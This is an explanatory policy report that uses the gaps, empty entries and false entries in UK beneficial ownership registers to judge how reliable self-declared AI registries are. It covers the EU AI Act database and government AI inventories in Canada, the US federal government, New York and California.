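# Unverified entries in AI registries: what beneficial ownership registers show about checks, audits and liability

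## What ownership registers and AI registries record

A beneficial ownership register is an official list of the people who ultimately own or control companies or property. An AI registry is an official list of AI systems, AI models or uses of AI, which governments also call an inventory or algorithm register. Both rely heavily on self-declaration, with companies reporting their own owners and organisations reporting the AI systems they build or use. The UK has had a public ownership register for ten years, long enough for researchers to count the missing and false entries. AI registries are newer and few authorities check them, so the older ownership registers are useful for studying what happens when nobody compares entries with the facts.

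### The person behind the flat

Suppose the land registry lists a Jersey company as the legal owner of a London flat. The company's only shareholder, a woman in Madrid, paid for the flat and will keep the money if the company sells it. She is the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company or property, whatever name is on the legal title. Until 2022, a journalist who looked up the flat would have found only the Jersey company, because Jersey did not publish the names of company owners.

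Transparency International UK's *Through the Keyhole* (2023) describes a real case much like this one. Riser Limited, a company in the British Virgin Islands, bought two Kensington apartments, one in 2006 for £940,000 and one in 2010 for £475,000. In a later UK filing, Riser named its beneficial owner as Manuel Vicente, a former vice-president of Angola who ran the state oil company when Riser bought the apartments. Offshore ownership is legal, and Transparency International UK says it does not make the money dirty. But people who have held high office carry a higher corruption risk, and nobody can look more closely at their property without knowing it is theirs.

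At the G8 summit in June 2013, the UK government promised a central register of company owners, and that October it decided to make the register public. Its press release, *Public register to boost company transparency*, argued that openness would help fight tax evasion and money laundering, and that investors would trust British companies more if they knew who ran them. David Cameron, then prime minister, said that knowing the legal owners of companies was not enough and that people also needed to know "who really benefits financially from their existence".

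The result was the register of people with significant control, or PSC register. The government's guidance, *Register of people with significant control*, dates the duty to report to 6 April 2016. A company officer must identify everyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or has significant influence or control in another way. The officer confirms the details with each person and has 14 days to send them to Companies House, the UK agency that keeps the register. According to *Summary guidance for companies* (2025), each entry includes the person's name, date of birth, nationality, country of residence and addresses, which of these tests the person meets, and a broad band for the size of the holding. The company must also report changes within 14 days and confirm its entry once a year, even if nothing has changed. If it cannot find out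 who its owners are, it files a notice explaining why instead of leaving the entry blank. Anyone can read the register, although people at serious risk of violence or intimidation can apply to keep their details off it. Failing to provide accurate information without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

If four people each hold exactly 25% of a company, none of them exceeds the threshold, and the company can truthfully report that it has no PSC unless one of them controls it in some other way.

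The PSC register left out foreign companies, including the one in Jersey. The government announced a register for them in 2016, but brought the law to Parliament only when Russia's invasion of Ukraine made ministers want the names of the real owners, so that they could freeze property connected with the war (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023, *Catch me if you can*). The Register of Overseas Entities (ROE) opened on 1 August 2022. A foreign entity must register before it buys, sells or transfers UK land, and entities that bought land in England and Wales as far back as 1999 had to register as well. The tests of ownership are close to those for the PSC register. Unlike the PSC register at first, the ROE requires a UK-regulated agent, such as a law firm or a bank, to carry out verification checks on the owners no more than three months before registration. The entity also receives an ID number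 that it must show the land registry, so an owner who skips registration will have trouble selling the flat (Companies House, *Register an overseas entity and its beneficial owners*). The entity must update or confirm its entry once a year. The public can see most of what it files, but not home addresses, full dates of birth or the details of trusts. Since 2025 people have been able to apply for the trust information (Companies House, 2026, *How the Register of Overseas Entities helps to tackle economic crime*).

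Trusts matter because they can separate the owner of the company from the person who benefits from the flat. Suppose the Jersey company holds the flat as trustee for the shareholder's nephew. An ROE entry that names only the shareholder would be true, even though her nephew benefits from the flat. The government has maintained that the ROE exists to reveal who owns the overseas entity. Advani and colleagues reply that there are many reasons to care who owns UK property, but little reason to care who owns an overseas entity for its own sake. If the aim is to freeze assets, they are surely right, since the flat is the asset.

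Governments disagree on how open such registers should be, so a filing that anyone can read in London can be closed to most people in Milan. On 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the EU rule that gave the general public access to company ownership data, ruling that it violated the rights to privacy and data protection (Freshfields, 2022). In a later case about Italian trust mandates, the court tied public access to a legitimate interest in the information (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Anti-money laundering*, 2026).

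### Systems, uses and models

Existing and proposed AI registries differ in whether they list the model, the software built on it, or an organization's use of that software. For example, an employer in Lyon might buy software that ranks job applicants. One firm wrote the software, another trained the language model it uses, and the employer decides how much the ranking counts.

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops or markets an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. It places stricter duties on high-risk systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or policing. Companies must enter high-risk systems in a central EU database before switching them on (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*). A provider that works in one of these areas but judges its own system not to be high-risk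 must still register it, with fewer details since the July 2026 amendments (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

It is unclear when the duty to register starts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the duty to register is in a separate article, and according to an account relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the amendments did not postpone that article, so the original August 2026 date could still hold. The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

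Public-sector inventories list uses of AI, and government departments report their own. Canada published a draft federal register in November 2025 and took comments until the end of March 2026. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, counts 409 entries and 23 data categories, counting French and English versions of the same category separately. An entry gives the system's name and purpose, the department responsible, who developed it, the vendor if the department bought it, whether it is in development, in use or retired, and whether it relies on personal data. Scassa would add whether a human oversees the system and at what point, and links to any published impact assessment.

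Other governments organize their AI registries differently. In the United States, Executive Order 13960 requires federal agencies to compile inventories of their AI use cases, and each department keeps its own. The UK's register of "algorithmic tools" records a standard set of information about each tool. Ontario's ministries report their AI uses to another ministry every year, and the list is not public.

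It is not obvious what counts as one use. Scassa contrasts an official who has a chatbot translate a single email, which hardly calls for an entry, with a department that routinely translates its incoming mail that way, which might. Two departments that use AI in the same way could therefore file different numbers of entries in good faith.

Registries of large models began as proposals. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that national governments register every generative model above a threshold near or slightly beyond GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market. Developers would disclose size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government in confidence, without handing over the model itself. Deceptive disclosure would bring substantial penalties, at minimum de-registration. De-registration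 would matter because it would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers would ask for proof of registration before buying. The ROE's ID number puts similar pressure on an overseas entity that wants to sell a flat.

A year later, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the idea in detail in *AI Model Registries* (2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis. They added fields for computing power, hardware, security measures and the results of the developer's own evaluations. Developers would register before deployment and confirm or correct their entries twice a year, and those who failed to comply would pay a penalty of a percentage of annual turnover. The registry would not require a licence or impose safety standards, and would mostly collect information that developers already have.

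Both were written about models that newer ones have long since overtaken. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their confidential registry with the EU's draft AI Act of the time, which would have required developers to enter such models in a public database. The Act as passed has a chapter on general-purpose models and regulates them according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament notes.

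### What makes an entry good enough

The international standard for ownership data comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. In March 2022 it tightened Recommendation 24, which covers companies and other legal persons, because its country reviews had found that efforts to stop their misuse were generally not effective enough. FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022) calls for information that is adequate for identifying the beneficial owner, "accurate - based on verification - and up-to-date". For the flat, adequate means the entry has enough detail to distinguish the woman in Madrid from everyone who shares her name. Accurate means she really is the owner and somebody has checked. Up to date means she hasn't sold the company since.

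FATF also tells countries not to depend on a single source. Both the company and a public register, or an equivalent mechanism, must hold the information, and countries should add other sources where needed, such as the records of banks and regulators. Officials can then compare a doubtful entry with another source.

FATF's three adjectives apply only to entries that exist, so missing entries need a separate measure. Completeness is the share of required entries that are on the register. Accuracy is the share of existing entries whose contents are true, and currency is the share that are still true today. Suppose the law covers 1,000 AI systems, providers have registered 800 of them, and 90% of those entries are true. Completeness is 80% and accuracy is 90%, but the registry correctly describes only 720 systems, or 72% of those it should cover.

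Completeness is the hardest of these to measure because it requires knowing how many entries there should be. For the ROE, Transparency International UK could compare the 19,790 entities on the register in February 2023 with the government's estimate that 32,440 foreign companies held UK land, which gives 61%. It could also search the land registry for the missing companies. It is much less clear what source could serve the same purpose for applicant-ranking software.

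How current an entry is depends partly on how often the rules require filing. A PSC entry should be at most a few weeks behind events. An ROE entry can lawfully be out of date for a year and two weeks, because updates are annual and have a 14-day grace period. McKernon and colleagues proposed twice-yearly filing for AI registries, which is more frequent than the ROE requires. But a provider can replace the model inside its product far more often than most people sell a company, and can do so without changing the product's name.

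### What oversight would use the entries for

Regulators would want to use an AI registry for several purposes. How good the entries must be before each use is safe depends on the purpose.

The most basic use of an AI registry is finding systems. A regulator that wants to know which employers in France rank applicants by software mainly needs the registry to be complete. Even a sloppy entry is enough if it has a working address, because the regulator can write and ask for the rest, whereas a missing entry leaves it with nobody to contact. Hadfield and colleagues expected "most if not all" compliance to come from people who mean no harm. They counted this in the registry's favour, since those who evade registration mark themselves out for scrutiny, but this happens only if the authorities find the unregistered model some other way.

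Choosing which systems to inspect depends more on the accuracy of the entries. An inspector with time for twenty visits will rank the entries by risk, using what the filers wrote about purpose, data and human oversight. Random mistakes would make this ranking less precise but still usable. However, a filer who wants to avoid a visit has good reason to make the system sound low-risk. Advani and colleagues make a similar point about property, noting that the people who keep their names off the published register "are not randomly selected". Imperfect data can still help inspectors choose. Companies House says that its analysts flag suspicious patterns of ownership in the ROE and pass them to other agencies, and that the tax authority has reported more opportunities to identify possible non-compliance as a result, though this is the agency's account of its own register.

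Tracing responsibility after an incident takes only one entry, but that entry has to be right. McKernon and colleagues start from ordinary company registration, which requires a company to name an agent who can accept the legal papers that begin a lawsuit. An applicant who believes that the software in Lyon turned her down because of her age likewise needs the provider's legal name and an address where papers will reach it. She also needs the entry as it stood on the day of the rejection, so a registry that overwrites old entries could be fully up to date and still not help her.

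Members of the public who want to know which AI systems are in use have the fewest ways to check an entry. An inspector can demand documents and a court can compel their disclosure, but a job applicant who reads in an entry that a person reviews every decision has no such power to check the claim.

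## How entries have failed in ownership registers

The register entry for the London flat could fail in five ways. If the Jersey company never registers, the entry is missing. If the company names its shareholder in Madrid, but the law either does not require it to name the nephew who benefits from the flat or withholds his name from the public, his details are lawfully out of scope. If the company registers but declares that it has no beneficial owner, the entry is present but empty. If it names the shareholder's accountant as the owner, the entry is false. If the shareholder sold the company in March and the entry still names her in November, the entry is out of date.

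Someone who looks up the flat often can't tell which of these has happened. A false entry looks like a true one, and an empty entry may be truthful, since some companies have nobody above the 25% threshold. This matters because each failure needs a different remedy. Companies House can write to a company that has not registered, but only a change in the law can widen the scope. Nobody can correct a false entry until somebody notices it.

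### Missing entries and gaps in the law

Advani and colleagues tried to separate rule-breaking from gaps in the law by comparing the Register of Overseas Entities with land registry records as of 1 August 2023. The two datasets shared no ID number, so the researchers matched company names, allowing for typos. A property passed their test only if the public could identify at least one valid beneficial owner and rule out any missing ones. Overseas entities held 152,000 properties in England and Wales, and 29% passed. For the other 71%, about 109,000 properties, essential information about the owners was missing or not public.

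Only a small part of this was demonstrable rule-breaking. The researchers began with 5,500 owners in the land registry data that they could not find on the ROE. They subtracted 300 that had bought before 1999 and so did not have to register, up to 800 that had already sold their land, and up to 1,100 that were probably on the ROE under a slightly different name. They based this last figure on a random sample of 100 unmatched owners, 13 of which they found on the register when they searched by hand. That left roughly 3,300 to 4,900 entities that had apparently broken the law by not registering, or 12% to 17% of all overseas entities with land in England and Wales. These entities held only 6% to 9% of the properties.

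Another 8,000 properties belonged to entities that had registered but named a company as their owner, and the researchers could find no legal ground for this. Together, the two groups account for at most 21,000 of the 109,000 properties, less than a fifth.

Trusts account for much more, and they often let owners stay hidden without breaking any rule. At least 69,000 properties were part of a trust structure, and in 2023 the law kept information about trusts from the public. For 18,000 of these properties, the overseas entity was itself the trustee, so it did not have to tell Companies House about the trust. The researchers estimate that no arm of government had the information for 17,000 of those.

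Advani and colleagues repeated their count using the government's standard. The government cares only about who owns the entity, and thinks it is enough for officials to see trust information. By that standard, essential information was still missing for 38% of the entities that the law covered and 31% of properties. The only rule-breaking included in this second count is failure to register, because the researchers could not measure other kinds.

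In the same month that the paper came out, Companies House's *The Register of Overseas Entities* (2023) reported compliance of around 90%. The two figures are compatible if complying means registering. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Post-Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* (2019) reported that over 99% of companies complied, and defined compliance as having filed ownership information. The compliant companies included the 12% that had filed only a statement that they had no PSC or were still looking for one. An AI registry that measures compliance by counting registrations will also miss entries that lack the information it was set up to collect.

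Officials can at least improve registration quickly. On the morning after the ROE deadline, Transparency International UK counted about 14,500 entities that had yet to register. Six months later, Advani and colleagues were left with 5,500 they could not match. On the PSC register, the number of companies with no current filing fell from 226,445 in July 2017 to 25,133 in January 2019. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy credits this fall to a strong enforcement programme.

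### The same exercise in 2026

Tax Policy Associates' *Who secretly owns Britain* (2026) repeated the comparison of land records with the Register of Overseas Entities (ROE) for nearly 100,000 properties, and concluded that the real owner was hidden in 44% of cases. In 8% of cases, the company holding the property had not registered. In 5% the company named only a foreign company as its owner, in 10% it said it had no beneficial owner, and in 21% it named only trustees.

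The drop from 71% to 44% is not evidence of progress, because the two studies used different methods. Advani and colleagues converted about 94,000 land titles into an estimated 152,000 individual properties, since one title can cover a whole block of flats. Tax Policy Associates did not make this conversion and sorted the owners into different categories, so it warns against comparing the counts directly.

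The 44% also depends on a disputed point of law. People who put property into a trust usually send the trustees a "letter of wishes", which is not legally binding. Tax Policy Associates argues that trustees nearly always follow it, so the person who wrote it has significant influence over the trust and belongs on the register. Professional trustees reply that such a client influences only a small part of the trust company's business, and so has no significant influence over the company. Tax Policy Associates answers that the legislation refers to the activities of the trust, which usually holds only one client's property, and it understands that the Department for Business and Trade agrees. One commenter on the analysis objected that the official guidance lists examples of influence over a trust, such as appointing the trustees or directing investments, but does not include leaving a letter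 of wishes.

If the trustees are right, most of that 21% is lawfully out of scope, and the share of properties with a hidden owner drops to about 23%. If Tax Policy Associates is right, the trust industry has been leaving names off the register on a very large scale.

Some of the gap has closed since Advani and colleagues wrote. According to the law firm Mourant, in *Changes to the Register of Overseas Entities and disclosure of information*, an entity that holds land as a nominee (in its own name but on someone else's behalf) must now identify the beneficial owner. Every trustee in the chain of ownership must also appear on the register, including the private trust companies that the original rules left out. Information about the trusts is still available only on application. Applicants used to have to name the trust, which usually only the people involved would know, but Mishcon de Reya's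 *Register of Overseas Entities* (2026) reports that this requirement ended on 9 July 2026.

Both studies measure the ROE against the land registry's list as if the list were correct, but it has errors too. The 2026 analysis counts Barclays Wealth Trustees (Jersey) as the unregistered owner of five properties, apparently because the company changed its name to Zedra Trustees without updating the land registry. The list also misses some foreign owners. Tax Policy Associates found foreign companies that the land registry had listed as British, including one with "incorporated in British Virgin Islands" in its name. It thinks this hides no more than about 100 owners from its analysis. It also found a £12 million house in Oxfordshire whose Panamanian owner was on neither of the land registry's lists of company owners, and it could not tell how many more such cases there might be.

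A single owner can also distort these counts. About 70% of the Singapore-owned properties lack a proper entry, but one company, whose directors were jailed for fraud, holds more than 1,000 of them and never registered.

### Empty entries

The largest visible problem on the PSC register is companies with no owner listed. In *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, Jofre and Knobel (2025) analysed 6.1 million entities for the research organisation Open Ownership. About 1.2 million (20%) listed no individual owner. Of these, 7% named another company instead, and 93% had no ownership record.

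Some of these companies broke the rules or made mistakes, and some have no owner above the threshold. Many countries require such a company to list a senior manager, so that every entry has a name on it. The UK does not require this on the PSC register, and the data alone can't show which of the 1.2 million are lawful.

Earlier work found signs that some companies were using the "no owner" statement to hide their owners. The campaign group Global Witness examined the PSC register as it stood in March 2018 and counted 335,010 companies that had filed this statement. At addresses shared by more than 100 companies, an average of 3% of companies said they had no PSC. At one business centre in Leeds, 95% of 1,157 companies said so, and a man with convictions for fraud and tax evasion was a director of 761 of them.

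An honest mistake can produce the same entry. In 2017 a property company belonging to Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, declared that it had no PSC, although he and his wife each held more than 25%. His spokesman blamed the accountant, and Global Witness did not allege that the error was deliberate. Companies House did not question such statements, so it took newspaper reporting to expose the mistake. A year later, Global Witness's *Getting the UK's House in Order* counted 336,224 companies with no owner listed, almost the same number as before.

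The ROE requires professional verification, but the agent who verifies a filing only has to check the owners whom the entity names. Advani and colleagues point out that the agent does not have to verify an entity's statement that it has no reasonable cause to believe it has any owners. Anyone who has to register but wants to stay anonymous therefore has an obvious reason to report no owner, because doing so avoids the check.

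In 2023, 2,300 entities on the ROE had no registered owner. Only 31 of them were listed on a regulated stock market, so that the public could have looked up their major shareholders elsewhere. A further 150 said they had identified only some of their owners. Advani and colleagues find it hard to imagine how an entity could know that a major shareholder exists but be unable to say anything about who it is.

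### False entries

The easiest false entries to find are the impossible ones. Jofre and Knobel found an entity with 41 individual owners who each claimed between 25% and 50% of the votes, which adds up to at least 1,025%. They checked by hand that the filing was on the register and called it clearly inaccurate. Global Witness found an owner whose date of birth was in the future, and a small bed and breakfast that had claimed the exemption for companies on a stock exchange. It also found 328 companies in circular structures, in which two companies name each other as owner, in 2018 and 487 in 2019. By then it had also found companies whose controllers were apparently under the age of two.

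A computer can catch all of these using only the register, but catching a plausible lie takes outside evidence. Transparency International UK describes one possible case, in which Lengard Projects told Companies House that it was incorporated in the British Virgin Islands. The land registry data lists only one company of that name, which owns a flat in London and is recorded as incorporated in Dominica. Transparency International UK found evidence that the two were related, and concluded that at least one of the stated locations was probably false. It could compare them only because two registers held information about what seemed to be the same company.

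Nobody has a good estimate of how many plausible entries are false. Some evidence comes from the government's 2019 review, for which a contractor asked 500 companies how many PSCs they had and compared the answers with the register. The numbers matched for 67% of the companies that answered. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy notes that some of the mismatches may come from mistaken answers or recent changes. Even where the numbers matched, the names could have been wrong.

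The second piece of evidence comes from 2018, when Companies House wrote to more than 3,000 companies that had named another company as their owner, possibly against the rules. Over 70% changed their records, 5% confirmed that the entry was correct, and Companies House was still pursuing the remainder. Companies House picked these companies because they looked suspicious, so 70% is a poor estimate of the error rate of the register as a whole. The responses do suggest that entries that look wrong usually are, and that a letter is often enough to get them changed.

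In *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025), Tax Policy Associates counted about 50,000 UK companies that named a foreign company as their controller. The rules allow this only in a few cases, such as when the foreign company is listed on a recognised stock exchange. Global Witness counted about 10,000 in 2018 and 8,872 in 2019, but it included only companies whose named controller was from a country with no eligible stock exchange, so the problem did not necessarily grow fivefold.

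The title of the 2025 analysis is harsher than its contents. Tax Policy Associates accepts that many companies misunderstood the rules, and that the Companies House website let them enter a foreign company without warning them. A company secretary who commented on the analysis described correcting such errors made by lawyers at large firms. The think tank first counted 65,000 companies, then removed those that were probably complying. Some of the remaining companies are hiding nothing. One is the British arm of an employee-owned American firm, and it names that firm as its owner when it should have stated that it has no person with significant control (PSC).

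A wrong entry can be more useful than the right one. A Jersey company that bought property in Mayfair for £94 million named a Bermudan company in the Brookfield investment group as its owner. Tax Policy Associates thinks this was an error and that the correct entry would probably have named nobody, because Brookfield has so many shareholders. But readers can learn from the wrong entry that the property belongs to Brookfield, which they could not have learned from the correct one.

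An entry with missing or invalid owner information can also make other entries less useful. The ROE lets an entity name another registered overseas entity as its owner, assuming that readers can look up the second entity's entry. Advani and colleagues found 3,700 entities that had done this. In 77% of these cases, the second entry did not give valid information about the owners either.

### Out-of-date entries

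Out-of-date entries are the least studied of the five failures, probably because spotting one requires knowing what changed and when. Ownership information changes often. In 2018 Companies House received 870,827 forms updating PSC details, about one for every four or five companies, though many may have recorded only a new address. In the government's survey, 10% of companies said that their PSCs had changed since they first filed, and 94% of that group said they had told Companies House. The 94% figure comes from only 60 companies reporting on their own compliance.

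The ROE can miss owners more easily because entities update their entries only once a year. Advani and colleagues point out that a new owner could join just after the annual filing and the entity could sell the land before the next one, without the buyer or anyone else ever learning that the owner existed.

Shelf companies are another likely source of stale entries. These are dormant companies that an agent sets up in advance to sell ready-made. Jofre and Knobel found one person whom the register names as the beneficial owner of 1,296 entities, and earlier investigations had linked that person to an agent that sells shelf companies. Such an entry may be true before the company is sold, but after the sale it is wrong until somebody changes it.

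### From missing to empty

Tax Policy Associates also grouped properties by when the overseas company bought them. The percentages below are shares of each group, rounded to whole numbers.

| Year of purchase | Not registered | Says it has no owner | Names only a foreign company | Names only trustees | Total hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 9% | 9% | 5% | 22% | 45% |
| 2023 | 2% | 12% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
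| 2024 | 2% | 11% | 6% | 12% | 31% |
| 2025 | 1% | 19% | 4% | 12% | 36% |

The figure in the first column probably fell because buyers' lawyers mention the duty to register, and banks do not want to lend against a property that the owner can't legally sell. Nobody in the transaction has a similar reason to question a statement that the buyer has no beneficial owner. The share of buyers making that statement has risen from 9% to 19%. Tax Policy Associates acknowledges that some companies really have no beneficial owner, but sees no obvious reason for their share to grow. It suggests that weak enforcement may have emboldened people to make false statements.

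This is plausible, but there are innocent explanations too. Pension funds and private equity funds often have no investor above 25%, in which case they should say so and list their managing officers. If funds made up more of the buyers in 2025, the share of truthful empty entries would rise. There is some reason to expect this over the long run, because tax changes between 2015 and 2017 removed several of the advantages to private buyers of holding UK property through an offshore company. But those changes can't explain a jump from 11% to 19% in a single year.

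Chance might explain the rise to 19% in 2025. The decimals in the percentages that Tax Policy Associates published are consistent with totals of about 1,580 purchases for 2025 and 4,220 for 2024. If so, the 19% is only about 300 purchases, and one or two funds with large portfolios could account for much of the rise. Similarly, about 60% of the holdings for Denmark have no declared owner, largely because a single fund manager took the view that nobody owns its property companies.

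The table also can't show whether people who used to skip registration now register and leave the entry empty, because each row covers different purchases. The share naming only trustees fell by more than the share that had not registered, so buyers might equally have moved from trusts to empty entries, or not moved at all. The total share of hidden owners rose again in 2025, but it is lower for every year since 2022 than for the older purchases. Of the owners who remain hidden, a growing share are behind a statement that nobody verifies.

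The two research teams disagree about what those statements usually mean. Advani and colleagues thought that most entities without a registered owner probably had no shareholder above the threshold. Tax Policy Associates says that in most cases the claim is incorrect. Neither team investigated a random sample of empty entries. Tax Policy Associates looked closely at the most expensive properties in the category and found questionable claims, but those are the properties that large funds are most likely to own. Until somebody takes such a sample, the rise from 9% to 19% justifies investigation but is a poor basis for accusing anyone.

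### How the official count reached zero

In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many overseas entities had failed to comply with the beneficial ownership rules in 2025. The Department for Business and Trade replied in *Foreign Companies* (2026) that Companies House "did not identify any cases of beneficial ownership non-compliance" that year and so had issued no penalties for it. The minister, Blair McDougall, explained that an entity must provide details of its beneficial owners or, if it cannot identify them, of its managing officers.

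Under that rule, an entity that says it has no owner and lists two Jersey directors has complied unless its statement is false, and Companies House would have to look beyond the form to find out. Tax Policy Associates counts the same entry as one in which the public can't see the owner. Its report of hidden owners behind 36% of the properties bought in 2025 and the minister's report of no cases identified can therefore both be accurate. The minister's figure includes only cases that Companies House found, so it depends on how thoroughly Companies House checked.

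Companies House has looked for missing entries. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2025) reports 4,800 warnings and 444 penalties relating to the Register of Overseas Entities, all for failing to register.

The minister's explanation does not cover every questionable entry. On 10 October 2025, a Jersey company called Store Holdings South bought part of a large site in central London for £793 million. It named another Jersey company, Store Holdings Group, as its beneficial owner. Tax Policy Associates says this looks like a breach of the rules, perhaps an accidental one. The option of listing managing officers does not explain this entry, because Store Holdings South did name an owner. Anyone who reads the entry can see that the owner is a company rather than a person, and Companies House had written to thousands of UK companies about much the same problem in 2018.

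Three days after the minister's answer, Companies House wrote on its blog that people who own property through an overseas entity "can no longer remain hidden" and that the rules were "being robustly enforced". The first claim is hard to reconcile with its own register, which includes thousands of entries without a human owner, many of them lawful. The Department for Business and Trade's *Property* (2026), a written answer from April, makes a more modest and more plausible claim. It says that more than 33,000 entities have registered, and cites a 2024 intelligence assessment which found it "almost certain" that the register had made it harder to hide who owns UK property. That can be true even if a third of recent buyers are still hidden, because nearly all buyers could have stayed hidden before 2022.

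### Registers outside the UK

The United States no longer requires most companies to register their beneficial owners. The Corporate Transparency Act had required companies to report them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, but an interim rule in March 2025 exempted all domestic companies. The final rule took effect on 14 August 2026 and makes the exemption permanent, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the country still have to report, and they can leave out owners who are US persons. FinCEN will also delete the information that US persons had already filed, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

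A Delaware company with no entry used to be breaking the law, but it no longer has to report. The register will be 100% complete if every foreign company that still has to report does so, even though it will contain no American companies.

Jersey, where the company behind the London flat is incorporated, has its own ownership register. But the Crown Dependencies, which include Jersey, and the UK's Overseas Territories have chosen to open their registers only to people who can show a "legitimate interest", according to a summary of parliamentary correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026). The UK government calls this an interim step towards full public access but has set no deadline for getting there. If the flat's entry in London records the company as having no beneficial owner, the natural place to check is Jersey's register, which most people can't read.

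## What is missing from AI registries so far

AI registries have failed in the same five ways as ownership registers, but the failures are harder to measure. Advani and colleagues could test the Register of Overseas Entities against the land registry, which had its own list of foreign owners. No comparable list exists for AI systems. Most of the known gaps were found when a reporter, an auditor or a litigant learned of a system some other way and then looked for it on the registry. These cases show that systems are missing, but they are rarely enough to estimate what share.

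### New York's nineteen programs

New York State published its first AI inventory on 30 December 2025. Thirteen of the state's roughly 100 agencies reported 19 programs, ranging from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people. The state's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS), which collected the entries, attached a notice that it had not "independently validated" them.

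New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* describes how reporters compared the list with state contract records and agencies' public statements. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools for checking documents and translating forms, but not the facial recognition system it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. Contract records showed that both the State Police and the state's homeland security department use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors threats, but only the homeland security department reported it. The State Police had no entries at all. The list also omitted software that a subcontractor of the Office of Children and Family Services uses to monitor and train caseworkers, although the office had publicised it. Chatbots at seven or more county social services departments were missing too.

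It is hard to tell from outside how many of these omissions broke the rules, because agencies can ask ITS to withhold an entry for privacy or safety reasons, and ITS has not said how many did. The State Police said that it uses Dataminr "for notifications only, not for criminal investigations", without saying whether it had reported the service. The director of ITS, Dru Rai, told a budget hearing in February 2026 that the list seemed short and that agencies might have held some systems back.

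In April 2025, the office of State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the state's AI policy and four agencies' use of AI that found central guidance and oversight inadequate, according to NYPPL's *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second* (2025). FingerLakes1's *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that the state had no inventory at that point and that agencies were largely interpreting a brief policy on their own. The auditors described training as "non-existent" and predicted that the coming inventory would miss some uses. ITS revised its policy in response, but the inventory still missed some uses.

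New York City has had longer to fix the same problem. DiNapoli's office audited the city in 2023, and an August 2026 follow-up found that the city had carried out each of the office's three recommendations only in part, according to Smart Cities Dive. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools.

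### California's zero

A 2023 California law requires a narrower annual inventory, limited to "high-risk automated decision systems". These assist or replace human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on someone's housing, job, credit, health care or treatment by the criminal justice system. For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology surveyed 204 agencies and got answers from 198. Its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reports zero high-risk systems.

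CalMatters (2025) identified possible high-risk systems at two departments that had reported having none. The corrections department uses an algorithm called COMPAS to score prisoners' likelihood of reoffending. The Employment Development Department had used AI tools from Thomson Reuters to give benefit claimants fraud scores, and over the Christmas holidays of 2020 it paused payments to 1.1 million people. About 600,000 of those claims later turned out to be legitimate. Jonathan Porat of the technology department told CalMatters that agencies interpret the law for themselves, and said, "I only know what they report back up to us."

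The second inventory came out in June 2026 and listed six high-risk systems in use. Three belong to the corrections department, including COMPAS, which it had used for at least a decade. Two monitor students at California State University for cheating, and the sixth is the Thomson Reuters fraud detection system. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) notes that state regulations require the corrections department to use COMPAS. Anyone who had read those regulations could have seen that the first inventory's count of zero was wrong.

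The technology department attributes the increase to more thorough evaluation, including meetings in which it questioned agencies about their systems, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). But the department says it met only with agencies that had reported a high-risk system, so the meetings can explain why entries were removed but not why new ones were added. Agencies that answered "none" were not questioned in this way, although they could file a late correction. Perhaps the instructions were clearer the second time, or perhaps the departments that CalMatters had named wanted to avoid further coverage.

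Six agencies withdrew seven systems in total, and eight stayed on the list (the six in use, one in development and one that the university had abandoned). Most of the withdrawals look right. One system was a cybersecurity tool, one was a camera system whose automated features were switched off, and one was a funding portal that, according to its agency, uses no machine learning or statistical modelling. The finance department's reason for withdrawing its bill-analysis system mostly repeats the legal definition and does not describe what the system does.

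If a registry's operators question only those who volunteer an entry, they will get better at removing systems that don't belong on it but learn nothing about the ones that are missing. Companies House had the same problem when professional agents verified the owners an entity named, but not its claim to have none.

### The federal count

The United States has the largest of these inventories, and the one with the longest history of complaints. In 2022, two years after the executive order that created it, researchers at Stanford reported that many agencies had not published an inventory. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies. It told 15 of them to add required information and ensure their data followed the official guidance.

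Participation has improved since then. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the number of agencies with entries rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, and that the number of entries grew about fivefold. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which runs the process, now merges the agencies' lists into one public file. The 2025 file lists 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

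Even these basic figures differ between sources. GovExec reports 56 submitting agencies rather than 41, possibly because it includes agencies that submitted a return with nothing to list. It also calculates growth of 105% from a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings calculates 69%, which implies a 2024 total of more than 2,100.

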